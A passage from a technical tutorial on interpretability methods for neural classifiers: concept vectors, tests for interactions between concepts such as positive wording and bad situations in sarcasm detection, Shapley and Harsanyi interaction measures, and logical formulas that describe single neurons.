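In the second version, no image has "red" without "triangle". In the third, no image has only one of the two. A user with such images can't test whether the concepts interact, because one or two of the four groups are empty. It therefore helps to count the groups and compare the concept vectors before computing any scores. A high similarity between concepts that should be unrelated is a reason to collect more balanced examples.

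### Choosing layers

Different layers can yield contradictory scores. In one Elements network, held-out accuracy for shapes was above 93% at every layer, but the TCAV scores for "cross" suggested that the concept raised the output for one class at one layer and lowered it at the next. Nicolson and colleagues measured agreement between layers on a scale from 0, where the layers are evenly split, to 1, where they all agree. The average was 0.84 for Elements and 0.87 for a network trained on ImageNet. But 23% of the agreement scores for Elements and 14% of those for ImageNet were 0.5 or lower, meaning at least a quarter of the layers disagreed with the rest.

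They recommend fitting concept vectors at several layers. For combinations, these should include layers well before the logits, because in many classifiers any interaction has already happened by the penultimate layer, but very early layers may not yet distinguish a bad situation from a good one.

### Filling the rare group

Even without entanglement, the group with both concepts can be small. If 5% of sentences have positive wording, 5% describe a bad situation and the two are independent, only 25 sentences in 10,000 will have both. Going by the figures from Riloff and colleagues, only about 90 of their 3,000 labelled tweets had a positive phrase shortly before a bad situation.

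The user can search for more examples or write them, for instance by changing only a few words in an existing sentence, so that "The train is cancelled again" becomes "Lovely, the train is cancelled again". If every such sentence starts with "lovely", the test may measure the response to that word instead of to positive wording. It helps to vary the phrasing and to include a set of natural sentences for comparison.

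### Noticing a missing concept

A list may also lack a concept that matters. Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept frustration*, try to detect this from contradictions among the concepts on the list. They imagine a traveller who thinks the Earth is flat and navigates by the distances to the North and South Poles. The traveller expects to move away from one pole when moving closer to the other. Diving into the ocean brings both poles closer, which the traveller cannot explain without the concept of depth.

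The method compares vectors for two known concepts, A and B, with an SAE feature D. The vectors for A and B come from a concept bottleneck model. A separate classifier without a bottleneck shows how the output responds to each vector. For any two vectors u and v, the method averages

P(1 − P) · (g · u) · (g · v)

over inputs for which this classifier's predicted probability P is between 0.2 and 0.8. Here g is the gradient of its logit, so the formula multiplies the sensitivities to the two vectors. Scaling the average to lie between −1 and 1 gives a similarity. It is positive if the output tends to respond to both vectors in the same way. The three vectors are frustrated if

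sign(A, B) ≠ sign(A, D) · sign(B, D)

where each sign is that of the similarity between the two vectors. For example, A and B might be opposed to each other although D is similar to both. The strength of the frustration is the size of D's similarity to A times the size of its similarity to B. The method reports the SAE feature for which this is largest.

In 600 simulated datasets, the score averaged 0.037 when hidden concepts opposed the relationships among the known ones, 0.028 when they reinforced them and 0.016 when they were independent. A missing concept can therefore cause little frustration. Low accuracy was a clearer sign of missing concepts. The bottleneck model averaged 70%, 72% and 78% in the three cases, while a classifier without a bottleneck reached about 94% in all of them.

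Parisini and colleagues also tried the method on sarcasm, with about 28,000 news headlines. They took three concepts from the outputs of an existing sentiment classifier: positive sentiment, negative sentiment and intensity, which is the logit for "neutral" with its sign reversed. In these headlines, positive and negative sentiment tended to exclude each other, but intensity rose with both. One bottleneck model learned only positive and negative sentiment, and another learned all three.

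They repeated the training ten times, each time holding back a different tenth of the headlines. The frustration between positive and negative sentiment averaged 0.045 without intensity and 0.005 with it, a significant difference (p = 0.0488). Ordinary cosine similarities, which ignore the classifier's output, showed no significant difference (p = 0.49). Accuracy was 73% without intensity and 81% with it, a difference that was not quite significant (p = 0.058).

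This is weak evidence. With ten folds, 0.0488 is the largest p-value below 0.05 that an exact version of their test can produce, and the folds are not independent because they share most of their training headlines. The estimated median difference was only 0.003, so a few folds seem to account for most of the change in the average. The researchers also knew beforehand that intensity formed a frustrated triple, and withheld it. The experiment suggests that adding such a concept reduces frustration, but not that a high score would lead a user to a concept nobody had thought of. An experiment with photographs of gulls and terns had the same design and p-value.

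The labels are another problem. They come from *News Headlines Dataset For Sarcasm Detection* (Misra, 2022), which counts every headline from the satirical website The Onion as sarcastic and every headline from the news site HuffPost as not sarcastic. A network can therefore do well by learning the two publishers' house styles.

Satire researchers have addressed this risk. *Detecting Satire in the News with Machine Learning* (2018) reports that a German satire detector reached only 88.2% accuracy on publishers absent from its training data. *FreSaDa* (2021), a French satire collection, uses different publishers for training and testing so that a model can't rely on a publisher's style.

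House style may have affected the bottleneck models too. Misra saw no clear difference in sentiment between the two sets of headlines, yet the model whose only concepts were positive and negative sentiment was right 73% of the time. Always answering "not sarcastic" would be right about 52% of the time. The model learned its concepts and its final answer together, so its sentiment vectors could also have encoded style.

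### A missing concept or an interaction

Frustration can also occur when no concept is missing. Consider two borderline sentences for the conjunctive classifier, one with very positive wording about a mildly bad situation and one with mildly positive wording about a very bad situation. Both have a logit of 0.75, or a probability of 0.68. Let D be the vector for positive wording minus the vector for a bad situation. The sensitivities are:

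| Sentence | Positive wording | Bad situation | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1, n = 0.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 | −2 |
| p = 0.5, n = 1 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 2 |

The average product is 11.25 for the two known concepts, 2 for positive wording and D, and −2 for a bad situation and D. The two known concepts are therefore similar to each other, but D is similar to positive wording and opposed to a bad situation. If an SAE found this direction, the method would report frustration, even though the classifier uses only p and n.

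By contrast, a logit that is a weighted sum of the activations never produces frustration, because its gradient is the same for every input and so the signs always agree. A high score is therefore a reason to look for a missing concept or an interaction.

Labelled examples make it easier to tell these apart. If only the two known concepts matter, outputs should be similar within each of the four groups, whether or not the concepts interact. If a third concept matters too, outputs will usually vary within at least one group. Some variation is normal, because wording varies in how positive it is and situations vary in how bad they are. The user can read the sentences with the highest and lowest outputs in each group and look for something else that separates them.

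If the user leaves out a concept, its effect can look like an interaction between the others. Suppose an additive detector computes the logit −2 + p + n + 3e, where e is 1 if the sentence ends in an exclamation mark and 0 otherwise. If 80% of the sentences with both concepts end in an exclamation mark and no others do, the average logit is −2 with neither concept, −1 with either one and 2.4 with both. Adding the separate effects would give only 0 for both. This gap disappears if the user compares only sentences without exclamation marks.

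### What tools can do

Some of this preparation can be automated. In *ConceptExplainer*, Huang, Mishra and colleagues (2022) describe an interactive system for people who are not experts in AI. It cuts the images of a class into segments and groups those with similar activations into candidate concepts. It then discards the candidates whose TCAV scores fail a t-test and clusters the rest, so that users can browse them and see which classes share similar concepts. They used it with ImageNet's 1.2 million images and 1,000 classes, for which collecting examples by hand would take far too long.

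The user still has to look at each cluster and decide what it shows, if anything. Huang and colleagues note that some noise is inevitable. The filter can also remove concepts whose effects cancel out, such as positive wording in the earlier sentiment model, so the user would never see them.

For text, a language model can quickly suggest concepts and write sentences for all four groups, including the rare one. Its suggestions are guesses, so they may omit a concept the network relies on. The user should check that each sentence fits its label and that the groups don't also differ in length, topic or word choice. The user should also test concept vectors fitted to the generated sentences on natural ones, since a vector that works only on the language model's prose may have captured the model's style instead of the concept.

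## Testing whether two concepts interact

A user who has examples of all four combinations of the two concepts can test a suspected interaction in three steps. The first step, which takes the least effort, is to compare sensitivities in existing inputs. The user can then change the two concepts deliberately and compare the four outputs, and finally repeat that comparison in many contexts.

### Comparing sensitivities

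The user computes the sensitivity to one concept for every input, as in TCAV, and averages it separately for inputs with and without the other concept. Splitting the inputs this way shows the conjunctive classifier's two sensitivities to positive wording, 4.5 and 0.5, which an overall average would hide. For the invented sentiment model that appeared to ignore positive wording, the TCAV score is 0.5 overall, but 1.0 for good situations and 0 for bad ones.

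This comparison takes no more computation than TCAV, so it is a good way to choose pairs of concepts for further testing. But a gap between the groups may have another cause, since sentences about bad situations may also be longer or angrier than the others. Two concepts can also interact without producing a gap, because sensitivities only measure the effect of very small steps. The penultimate layer is a poor place to run the comparison, because a gap is impossible there in many classifiers.

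### The interaction contrast

Changing only the two concepts is more reliable. For sarcasm, the user could write these four sentences. In f11, f10, f01 and f00, the first digit is 1 if the wording is positive and the second is 1 if the situation is bad. The table gives each classifier's logit, with the probability in brackets.

| Sentence | Output | Conjunctive | Additive |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Lovely, the train is late again" | f11 | 3 (0.95) | 3 (0.95) |
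| "Lovely, the train is on time again" | f10 | −1.5 (0.18) | 0.5 (0.62) |
| "The train is late again" | f01 | −1.5 (0.18) | 0.5 (0.62) |
| "The train is on time again" | f00 | −2 (0.12) | −2 (0.12) |

The interaction contrast is

f11 − f10 − f01 + f00 = (f11 − f01) − (f10 − f00)

The right-hand side is the effect of positive wording in a bad situation minus its effect in other situations. On logits, this difference is 4.5 − 0.5 = 4 for the conjunctive classifier and 2.5 − 2.5 = 0 for the additive one. The contrast is positive when the two concepts together raise the output by more than the sum of their separate effects, and negative when they raise it by less, for example because either concept alone is enough.

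Any two sentences that differ in one concept should differ by a single edit. "The train is here" and "Lovely, the train is early" are a poor pair for measuring the effect of wording, because the situation changes too.

Instead of rewriting sentences, the user can change activations. The user starts with a sentence that has neither concept, adds the vector for positive wording, the vector for a bad situation, or both, and lets the rest of the network compute the output. This is quick, but entangled vectors can produce an interaction that isn't there. For example, a detector with the logit −2 + 4n² ignores wording. If the vector for a bad situation is (0, 1) and the vector for positive wording is the entangled (0.8, 0.6) from the earlier example, then starting from p = n = 0, the logits are 8.24 with both vectors, −0.56 with the wording vector, 2 with the situation vector and −2 with neither.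 The contrast is 4.8, although wording has no effect on the detector. Adding both vectors also raises n to 1.6, which is beyond the range of any real sentence.

### Logits or probabilities

Measured on probabilities, the contrast is about 0.71 for the conjunctive classifier and −0.17 for the additive one. The additive classifier's contrast is negative because a probability can't exceed 1, so the second concept has less room to raise it once the first has raised it. A user who reports a contrast therefore has to state the scale.

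Logits are better for testing whether a network combines concepts or just adds up the evidence for each. Probabilities are more useful if someone acts on them, for instance by hiding every comment with a probability above 0.9. For classifiers with several classes, *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) converts the probability P of one class into log(P / (1 − P)), which behaves like a logit.

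Some interactions disappear when the outputs are measured on a different scale. Even the conjunctive classifier would be additive for these four sentences on a scale that stretched the distance between −2 and −1.5 enough. But no scale that keeps the outputs in the same order could make the sentiment model additive, because positive wording raises its output in some sentences and lowers it in others. A reversal like this is stronger evidence of an interaction than a difference in the size of an effect.

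### Why derivatives can miss an interaction

*Explaining Local, Global, And Higher-Order Interactions In Deep Learning* (Lerman, Venuto and colleagues, 2020) measures interactions with the mixed second derivative, ∂²F/∂x₁∂x₂, which is the rate at which the slope of F in x₁ changes as x₂ rises. The paper gives the example F = x₁ sin(x₂) + cos(x₃). The mixed derivative for x₁ and x₂ is cos(x₂), so these two variables interact. Every mixed derivative involving x₃ is 0, so x₃ does not interact with x₁ or x₂.

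The mixed derivative of the logit in p and n is 4 everywhere for the first sarcasm detector and 0 everywhere for the second, the same as their contrasts. In general, the contrast of a smooth function is its mixed derivative integrated over the square with the four points as corners.

The mixed derivative fails to detect interactions in many real networks because they use the ReLU, a unit that outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. A network built only of weighted sums and ReLUs computes a function made of flat pieces joined at creases. The slopes are constant on each piece, so second derivatives are 0 there, and they are undefined on the creases. For example, the function max(0, p + n − 1) computes AND, since it is 1 if both concepts are present and 0 otherwise. Its contrast is 1, but its mixed derivative is 0 everywhere except on the crease p + n = 1, where it is undefined,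 so detecting the interaction requires a step large enough to cross the crease.

Lerman and colleagues replace ReLUs with GELUs, which have a similar shape but no corner. This works for a network that the user trains, but it changes an existing one. For classifiers, they rely on the softmax, the formula that turns logits into probabilities, to provide the curvature. In a ReLU network, all of the curvature within a piece then comes from the softmax, which can make concepts appear to interact when they don't in the logit. The additive classifier's logit has no interaction, but the mixed derivative of its probability is 0.50 for a sentence with neither concept and −0.36 for one with only positive wording.

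### Repeating the test

The contrast from a single set of four sentences may reflect only one word or topic, so the user should write many varied sets and compute a contrast for each. If 50 sets give an average contrast of 3.6 with a standard deviation of 2, the 95% interval for the average is about 3.0 to 4.2. The sample size is 50, not 200, because each set of four sentences gives one contrast.

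Using the same topic throughout a set also reduces noise, because any amount the topic adds equally to all four logits cancels out of the contrast. Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, apply this idea to methods that remove an input feature by replacing it with values from randomly drawn examples. They use the same draws for all four combinations. They prove that this makes the contrast vary less than separate draws would if the outputs of combinations that differ in one feature tend to vary together more than the outputs of combinations that differ in both.

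Contrasts with opposite signs can cancel out in the average, such as +4 in half of the sets and −4 in the other half. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* therefore also reports the average absolute value of the interaction. It estimates uncertainty from 300 random resamples and ignores effects below a threshold, by default a tenth of the standard deviation of the model's outputs. A threshold is useful because even a trivial interaction becomes statistically significant with enough sentences.

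The user also needs controls. Replacing "lovely" with a neutral opening such as "today" should give a contrast near 0. If it doesn't, the detector may be responding to the extra word and comma. For changes to activations, the control is a random vector of the same length. If random vectors often give contrasts of 3, a contrast of 3.6 is very weak evidence that the concepts interact.

Testing many pairs produces false positives. Even if none of the 190 pairs in a list of 20 concepts interact, about 9 or 10 will appear to interact in a test at the 0.05 level. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, which gives 0.00026 here. This strict threshold can miss weak interactions. Alternatively, the user can pick a few promising pairs on one half of the data and test only those on the other half.

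### Correlated concepts

In *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019) trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones on a dataset where 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical ones were green. The network still learned to ignore colour, and its prediction stayed the same when they recoloured a bar, but colour had a TCAV score of 1.0.

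They propose measuring the causal concept effect instead:

CaCE = E[f | do(C = 1)] − E[f | do(C = 0)]

Here E is the average over inputs, and "do" means setting the concept C to present or absent while leaving everything else unchanged. For colour in the bar images, the effect was 0.

Like other separate scores, a single causal effect can be the same for both sarcasm detectors. But the user can apply "do" to two concepts at once:

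E[f | do(A = 1, B = 1)] − E[f | do(A = 1, B = 0)] − E[f | do(A = 0, B = 1)] + E[f | do(A = 0, B = 0)]

This is the interaction contrast, averaged over inputs. It protects against correlations that would distort a simple split of existing sentences, such as the one involving exclamation marks in the earlier example, as long as the edits don't change the punctuation.

The method assumes that one concept can change while the others stay fixed. That is easy for coloured bars, but impossible if two concepts exclude each other. For photographs, Goyal and colleagues train a generator to produce pairs of images that differ only in the chosen concept. They expect this to reduce the problem of correlated concepts but probably not remove it, because the generator learns from the same correlated data and might add cars when asked for bicycles. Similarly, a language model asked to rewrite a sentence so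 that it describes a worse situation may also make the wording gloomier.

### Unnatural inputs

A network's response to an input unlike anything in its training data can create a false interaction, because an error in any of the four outputs changes the contrast by the same amount. Suppose a user masks the words that describe the bad situation in "Lovely, the train is late again", which leaves "Lovely, the train is" and a gap. If the additive classifier gives this fragment a logit of −1 instead of 0.5, the contrast rises from 0 to 1.5.

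Replacing a feature with its value from another example can also produce impossible combinations, such as a two-year-old with a driving licence. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* tries drawing replacements only from similar examples. This keeps the inputs more realistic, but it changes what the test measures, because correlated features then tend to change together.

For concepts, it is usually best to write natural sentences and have someone who doesn't know the purpose of the test look for odd ones. The user can also remove each concept in two ways, for example by replacing "late again" with "on time again" and with "at platform four". If the contrast is large with one replacement and vanishes with the other, the replacement probably caused it.

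### More than two concepts

With a third concept, the contrast for a pair may depend on whether the third is present. Let v(S) be the output when only the concepts in the set S are present. The contrast for concepts i and j in the context S is

Δ(i, j, S) = v(S with i and j) − v(S with i) − v(S with j) + v(S)

The Shapley interaction index averages these contrasts first over all contexts of the same size and then over the sizes, so each size counts equally.

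The Harsanyi dividend instead isolates what a set of concepts contributes beyond all its smaller subsets:

H(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) · v(T)

The sum runs over all subsets T of S, including the empty set and S itself, and |S| is the number of concepts in S. For a pair, this is the contrast with all other concepts absent.

If there are only two concepts, the only context is the empty one, so the index and the dividend both equal the interaction contrast. With three or more concepts, the two can differ. Suppose the conjunctive classifier adds its 4 points for the combination only if the sentence also ends in an exclamation mark. The contrast for positive wording and a bad situation is 0 without the exclamation mark and 4 with it. The Harsanyi dividend is 0 for the pair and 4 for all three concepts, while the Shapley interaction index for the pair is 2. The dividends describe the classifier exactly,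 and for any model they add up to the output with every concept present. The index is a shorter summary, but it makes a three-way interaction look like a two-way one.

The size of the context can matter in real networks too. Deng and colleagues studied networks for images, text and 3D shapes. They found that pairs of input variables interacted strongly when very few or nearly all of the other variables were present, and only weakly in between. A test on complete sentences may therefore give a different result from one that masks half of the words.

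Research on Harsanyi dividends uses "concept" in another sense. In *Explaining Generalization Power of a DNN Using Interactive Concepts*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023) use "interactive concept" for any set of input variables with a large dividend, such as the image patches that show the eyes, nose and mouth of a face. They found that 80 to 95% of the possible sets had almost no effect. But they don't think the sets with large dividends exactly fit human concepts, and the formula doesn't require them to. A large dividend for a set containing "lovely" and "late" shows that a model combines two words in one sentence, not that it recognises positive wording and bad situations in general.

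### A study of metaphors

In *Investigating the Impact of Conceptual Metaphors on LLM-based NLI through Shapley Interactions* (2025), Sengupta, Muschalik and colleagues calculated interactions between pieces of information in a prompt. They gave language models 1,500 pairs of sentences, such as "The news just got you all hyped" and the metaphorical "The news inflamed your temper", and asked whether the first sentence implied or contradicted the second. The prompt could also contain the metaphor's source domain (here "fire"), its target domain ("emotions") and an explanation.

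They tested five models with all eight combinations of these additions, each with no worked examples and with ten. The measure was the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms. These are the results without worked examples for two of the models:

| Added to the prompt | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.632 | 0.903 |
| Source domain | 0.547 | 0.814 |
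| Target domain | 0.681 | 0.793 |
| Both domains | 0.643 | 0.786 |
| Explanation | 0.839 | 0.849 |
| Explanation and source domain | 0.803 | 0.794 |
| Explanation and target domain | 0.833 | 0.586 |
| Explanation and both domains | 0.845 | 0.946 |

For Mistral, the contrast between the two domains is 0.643 − 0.547 − 0.681 + 0.632 = 0.047 without the explanation and 0.048 with it, so the Shapley index and the Harsanyi dividend are both about 0.05. This positive interaction means only that the source domain lowered the score less when the target domain was present. Adding both domains still gave a lower score than adding only the target domain.

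Sengupta and colleagues limited their Shapley analysis to the two smallest models to save computation, but their scores allow the same calculation for Llama 70B. Its contrast is 0.082 without the explanation and 0.415 with it. The Harsanyi dividend for the two domains is therefore 0.08, but the Shapley index is 0.25. Much of this difference comes from the unusually low score of 0.586, so it would be wise to repeat that measurement before interpreting the difference.

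In seven of the ten settings, the best score came from a prompt with at least one domain. In three of them, adding everything gave a significant result after a Bonferroni correction. In Sengupta and colleagues' table, adding the explanation alone helped only the two smallest models and lowered the scores of the other three, although they write that the explanation improved the score in every setting. The explanations also came from the original dataset, where they justify the correct answer, so they may have revealed it.

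For single sentence pairs, the paper split the text into at most nine phrases. With the three additions, this made up to 12 parts and 4,096 combinations. Testing about 172 sentence pairs took roughly 40 hours on one high-end graphics processor. The parts were pieces of text in the prompt, so their interactions show which pieces mattered together, but not what happened inside the model. The paper therefore goes too far in concluding from such cases that the model may reason about metaphors much as people do.

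### Searching for interactions in long texts

When a user has no particular pair in mind, trying every combination quickly becomes impossible. A text of 100 words contains about 79 million sets of up to five words. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) presents a search method that works for inputs with about 1,000 parts. One example is a review with the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score words separately give "never" and "fails" each a positive score, whereas SPEX finds that they work as a pair.

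SPEX masks many different selections of words and records the model's output for each. It uses a Fourier transform to describe the outputs as a sum of terms, one for each set of words. A term's sign depends on whether an even or odd number of its words are masked. With only two words, the coefficient of the pair is a quarter of the interaction contrast. SPEX assumes that only a few coefficients are large and chooses which selections to mask using a technique from error-correcting codes. It can then identify the sets with large coefficients from the outputs without testing each set separately.

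Kang and colleagues measured how well explanations predicted a model's output after masking random parts of its input, and SPEX did up to 20% better than methods that don't account for interactions. For one question with 128 sentences of background text, the strongest three-way interaction SPEX found was between exactly the three sentences that people had marked as necessary for the answer.

Kang and colleagues also changed the trolley problem, a well-known moral puzzle, so that the trolley was heading away from the five people. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini still gave the wrong answer about pulling the lever 92.1% of the time. Using SPEX, they found that the two occurrences of "trolley" together with "pulling" and "lever" pushed the model towards that answer. They suspect that the model had learned the original puzzle too well. Replacing "trolley" with another vehicle would be an easy way to check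 this.

SPEX needs about 20,000 model runs for a text of 100 words. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reduced this number about tenfold by also using the fact that strong interactions tend to contain smaller strong interactions. They listed the strongest interactions in each of 20 examples from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task. Removing one member from a listed set left another listed set more than 80% of the time. Decision trees are good at learning such nested patterns, so ProxySPEX trains a collection of them to imitate the model's outputs on masked inputs and reads the interactions from the trees. Its predictions were about 15 to 25% more accurate than those of a linear method without interactions.

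Interactions without this nested structure are harder to find. If the output is the XOR of three inputs, no single input or pair has any effect on average, so an algorithm that builds a tree by choosing one input at a time has no basis for choosing any of them. The trees' outputs can also differ from those of the model they approximate. In *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) add an estimate of this difference as a correction, and report lower errors than ProxySPEX across 54 datasets. They recommend the correction mainly for fewer than 30 inputs, because it becomes noisy as the number of inputs and the size of the interactions grow.

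All of these methods find interactions between words, sentences or image patches, and some of these interactions have nothing to do with concepts. For instance, *Shapley Interactions for Complex Feature Attribution* found that language models combine two words less additively if both belong to the same idiom. But the methods can suggest concepts to test. If the strongest pairs in many sarcastic sentences are "lovely" with "late", "great" with "flu" and "thrilled" with "audit", the user has a good reason to write sets of four sentences to test whether positive wording and bad situations interact.

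### When one number is too little

A correct contrast can have more than one explanation. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* compares an OR with both inputs active to an AND with one input inactive. For an OR detector and a sentence containing both concepts, the contrast is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, because either concept alone activates the detector.

Suppose we explain an AND detector's output for "Lovely, the train is on time again" by comparing it with "The train is late again". The detector outputs 0 for both sentences. Taking only the wording from the explained sentence gives "Lovely, the train is late again", for which the detector outputs 1. Taking only the situation gives "The train is on time again", for which it outputs 0. The contrast is 0 − 1 − 0 + 0 = −1 again, but this time the good situation prevents the wording from having an effect.

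The study therefore labels each feature as inactive, standalone, amplified, redundant, gated or reversed by comparing its effect alone with its effect in context. "Redundant" fits the OR case and "gated" fits the AND case. In tests with known answers, the labels were correct for these two patterns about 75% of the time, whereas interaction values alone could not distinguish them. In a model of medical insurance costs, smoking had a large effect on its own, and its interaction with the other features changed sign at a body-mass index of 30.

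Aghilar and colleagues make a similar case against giving each pair one signed number, using the XOR of three random inputs. The best guess of the output stays at ½ until all three inputs are known, when it becomes 0 or 1. The contrast for a pair is 0 if the third input is unknown and ±½ if it is known. The Shapley interaction index averages these to ±¼, which wrongly suggests that pairs matter. The Harsanyi dividend for each pair is 0, so anyone who looks only at pairs would miss the interaction.

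One proposal gives each feature three numbers, based on how much the feature reduces the model's error in different contexts. Unique value is the smallest reduction in any context. Redundancy is the reduction from the feature alone minus the smallest reduction, and synergy is the largest reduction minus the reduction from the feature alone. For each input of the three-way XOR, unique value and redundancy are 0 and synergy is ½.

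The same calculation works for the sarcasm detectors, with the rise in the logit in place of the reduction in error. Positive wording then has a unique value of 0.5 and a synergy of 4 in the conjunctive classifier, and a unique value of 2.5 and no synergy in the additive one. Redundancy is 0 in both.

Aghilar and colleagues state that their proof covers this XOR example and is not a general impossibility result. A user who also calculates the Harsanyi dividend for all three inputs will see the interaction. Because the three numbers from Aghilar and colleagues depend on the smallest and largest effects, a single noisy measurement can change them, and the unique value can come out too high if the user tests only some contexts.

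For two concepts, publishing the four outputs alongside the contrast is simpler. Readers can then see whether a contrast of −1 comes from two concepts that can replace each other or from one that blocks the other.

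## Describing neurons by logical combinations of concepts

The interaction contrast shows how a whole model responds to two concepts. To find where the network combines them, a user can look at single neurons, which each compute one of a layer's activations. A neuron fires for an input when its activation is above a chosen threshold. If a neuron in a sarcasm detector fires only for positive wording about bad situations, "positive wording AND bad situation" describes it better than either concept alone.

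*Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) introduces a method that automatically searches for logical combinations of concepts to describe each neuron. The method extends Network Dissection, which labels each neuron with the single concept that fits it best.

### From activations to a formula

The method has four steps:

1. Run a labelled probe dataset through the network and record the neuron's activations. In an image network, a neuron has a coarse grid of activations for each image, which the method stretches until every pixel has a value.
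2. Turn the activations into a mask, with 1 where the neuron fires and 0 elsewhere. For images, Mu and Andreas set the threshold so that each neuron fires at 0.5% of all pixels.
3. Compare this mask with a mask for each concept, which marks the pixels where the concept appears.
4. Combine the best concepts into longer formulas with AND, OR and NOT, and keep the formulas that fit best.

The measure of fit is intersection over union:

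IoU = (places where the neuron fires and the formula is true) / (places where the neuron fires, the formula is true, or both)

The score is 1 for a perfect match and 0 if the two never overlap. For text, the places can be whole sentences instead of pixels. Suppose 200 of 1,000 sentences have positive wording, 200 describe a bad situation and 80 do both. A hypothetical neuron fires for 100 sentences: 70 with both concepts, 10 with only positive wording, 10 with only a bad situation and 10 with neither.

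| Formula | Sentences that match | Matches for which the neuron fires | Union | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| positive wording | 200 | 80 | 220 | 0.36 |
| bad situation | 200 | 80 | 220 | 0.36 |
| positive wording OR bad situation | 320 | 90 | 330 | 0.27 |
| positive wording AND bad situation | 80 | 70 | 110 | 0.64 |

The two concepts have the same score, but the formulas show that the neuron responds mainly to the combination.

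With 1,105 concepts, there are far too many formulas to try them all, so Mu and Andreas use beam search. At each formula length, the search keeps the ten best candidates and extends each with every other concept and each operator. It then scores the results, about 33,000 formulas per round, and repeats. The search can miss a good formula if the formula's first part doesn't make the top ten.

One neuron in an image network has an IoU of 0.14 for "water", 0.15 for "water OR river" and 0.16 for "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". The last formula suggests that the neuron detects water that isn't blue.

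### Neurons in an image network

Mu and Andreas applied the method to the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, a network that classifies scenes in photographs. The mean IoU rose from 0.059 for single concepts to 0.099 for formulas of up to ten concepts, a gain of 68%. For one neuron, the best single concept was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A formula of ten concepts raised the IoU to 0.17 and showed that the neuron responded to sports fields in general, except football fields.

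They then read the formulas of 128 randomly chosen neurons. They judged that 69% detected a meaningful combination and 31% were polysemantic, meaning they fired for at least some unrelated concepts. Of the 88 meaningful neurons, 50 had formulas made of related words, such as parts of a bathroom. Another 28 had formulas made of words that seemed unrelated, but the images had something in common. For example, "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" described a neuron that detected vertical rails, for which the dataset had no label. The other 10 detected a special case of a concept, like the neuron for water that isn't blue.

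This is useful for finding combinations that nobody thought of beforehand. But a person still has to look at the images to see that cradles, buses and fire escapes all have rails.

### Neurons in a language network

The second network took two sentences and classified whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Mu and Andreas examined neurons in its penultimate layer, using 10,000 sentence pairs. The concepts were the 2,000 most common words and the parts of speech in either sentence, plus four levels of word overlap between the two. A program can label these concepts without human help, but they include nothing like "bad situation".

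Many neurons followed crude rules. One fired mostly when the first sentence contained "man" and the second did not, and it pushed the network towards "contradiction". Another fired when the second sentence contained "nobody", and a third when the two sentences shared most of their words.

Mu and Andreas measured the network's accuracy on the inputs that made each neuron fire, to test whether it was higher for neurons that their formulas described well. In the image network, accuracy rose with IoU (a correlation of 0.31), but in the language network it fell (−0.60). They attribute the difference to the concepts available. Objects and colours are relevant to scenes, whereas a language neuron that a few words can describe is probably using a shortcut. A high IoU therefore shows that a neuron is easy to describe in the chosen concepts, but the network may be less accurate when that neuron fires.

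### Editing inputs to fool the model

Mu and Andreas also used the formulas to design misleading inputs. The neuron for water that isn't blue contributed strongly to the answer "swimming hole". When they coloured the water in a picture of a swimming hole blue, the answer changed to "grotto", and several other networks trained on the same photographs made the same mistake. Another neuron, which fired for ice and igloos, contributed to the answer "clean room". Pasting an igloo into a picture of a corridor changed the answer from "corridor" to "clean room", but only in the network they examined.

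Mu and Andreas tested the language network on a pair of sentences. The first, "Three women prepare a meal in a kitchen", implies the second, "The ladies are cooking". They then changed the second sentence to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking", which the first neither implies nor contradicts. The network answered "contradiction", as expected from the formula for the "nobody" neuron.

Because these examples were built by hand, they show that a formula can reveal a weakness but not how often it will. They also don't prove that the chosen neuron caused the change, because an edit affects many neurons at once. A helpful test would be to restore that neuron's original activation after the edit and check whether the original answer returns.

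### When a higher IoU means little

The best formula of up to ten concepts always fits at least as well as the best single concept, because a formula can consist of just one concept. Mu and Andreas found a statistically significant 68% gain in mean fit, but allowing longer formulas could hardly have lowered the mean.

A low IoU is easy to raise by adding concepts with OR. A newly covered place is a hit if the neuron fires there and a miss if it doesn't. The IoU rises whenever the ratio of hits to misses exceeds the current IoU. At an IoU of 0.14, one hit for every seven misses is enough.

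Some of these hits can be luck. Suppose a neuron fires at random for 10% of sentences, and the concepts include 2,000 words that each occur in three sentences. About two of these words will occur only in sentences for which the neuron fires. Adding them to the formula raises the IoU, but the neuron would fire for only about 10% of new sentences that contain them.

A user should therefore search for formulas on one part of the dataset and measure the IoU on another. It also helps to run the same search on a control with nothing to find, such as the neuron's masks shuffled among the images. If longer formulas raise the IoU as much for the control as for the neuron, the extra concepts explain nothing about the neuron.

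The held-out examples should reflect how common each kind of input is. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, had a language model write rules in plain words for SAE features, based on the tokens (words and pieces of words) that activate them. It produced a rule for 79% of randomly chosen features, but only 26% passed a test on held-out tokens. For features that respond to a letter of the alphabet, the description "contains the letter" scored 0.78 on a sample with equal numbers of each kind of token, but no description scored above 0.65 on the whole vocabulary. The balanced sample contained too few of the ordinary tokens that a broad description wrongly includes.

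A neuron that fires often can have a high IoU with a nearly uninformative formula, because a formula that is true of every input has an IoU equal to the share of inputs on which the neuron fires. One neuron in the language network had an IoU of 0.586, far above those of the "man" and "nobody" neurons. Its formula was true if the first sentence contained a noun and the second did not contain "sleeping", "alone" or "nobody", which is the case for most sentence pairs. Mu and Andreas list the neuron's function as unclear.

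### Weaker activations

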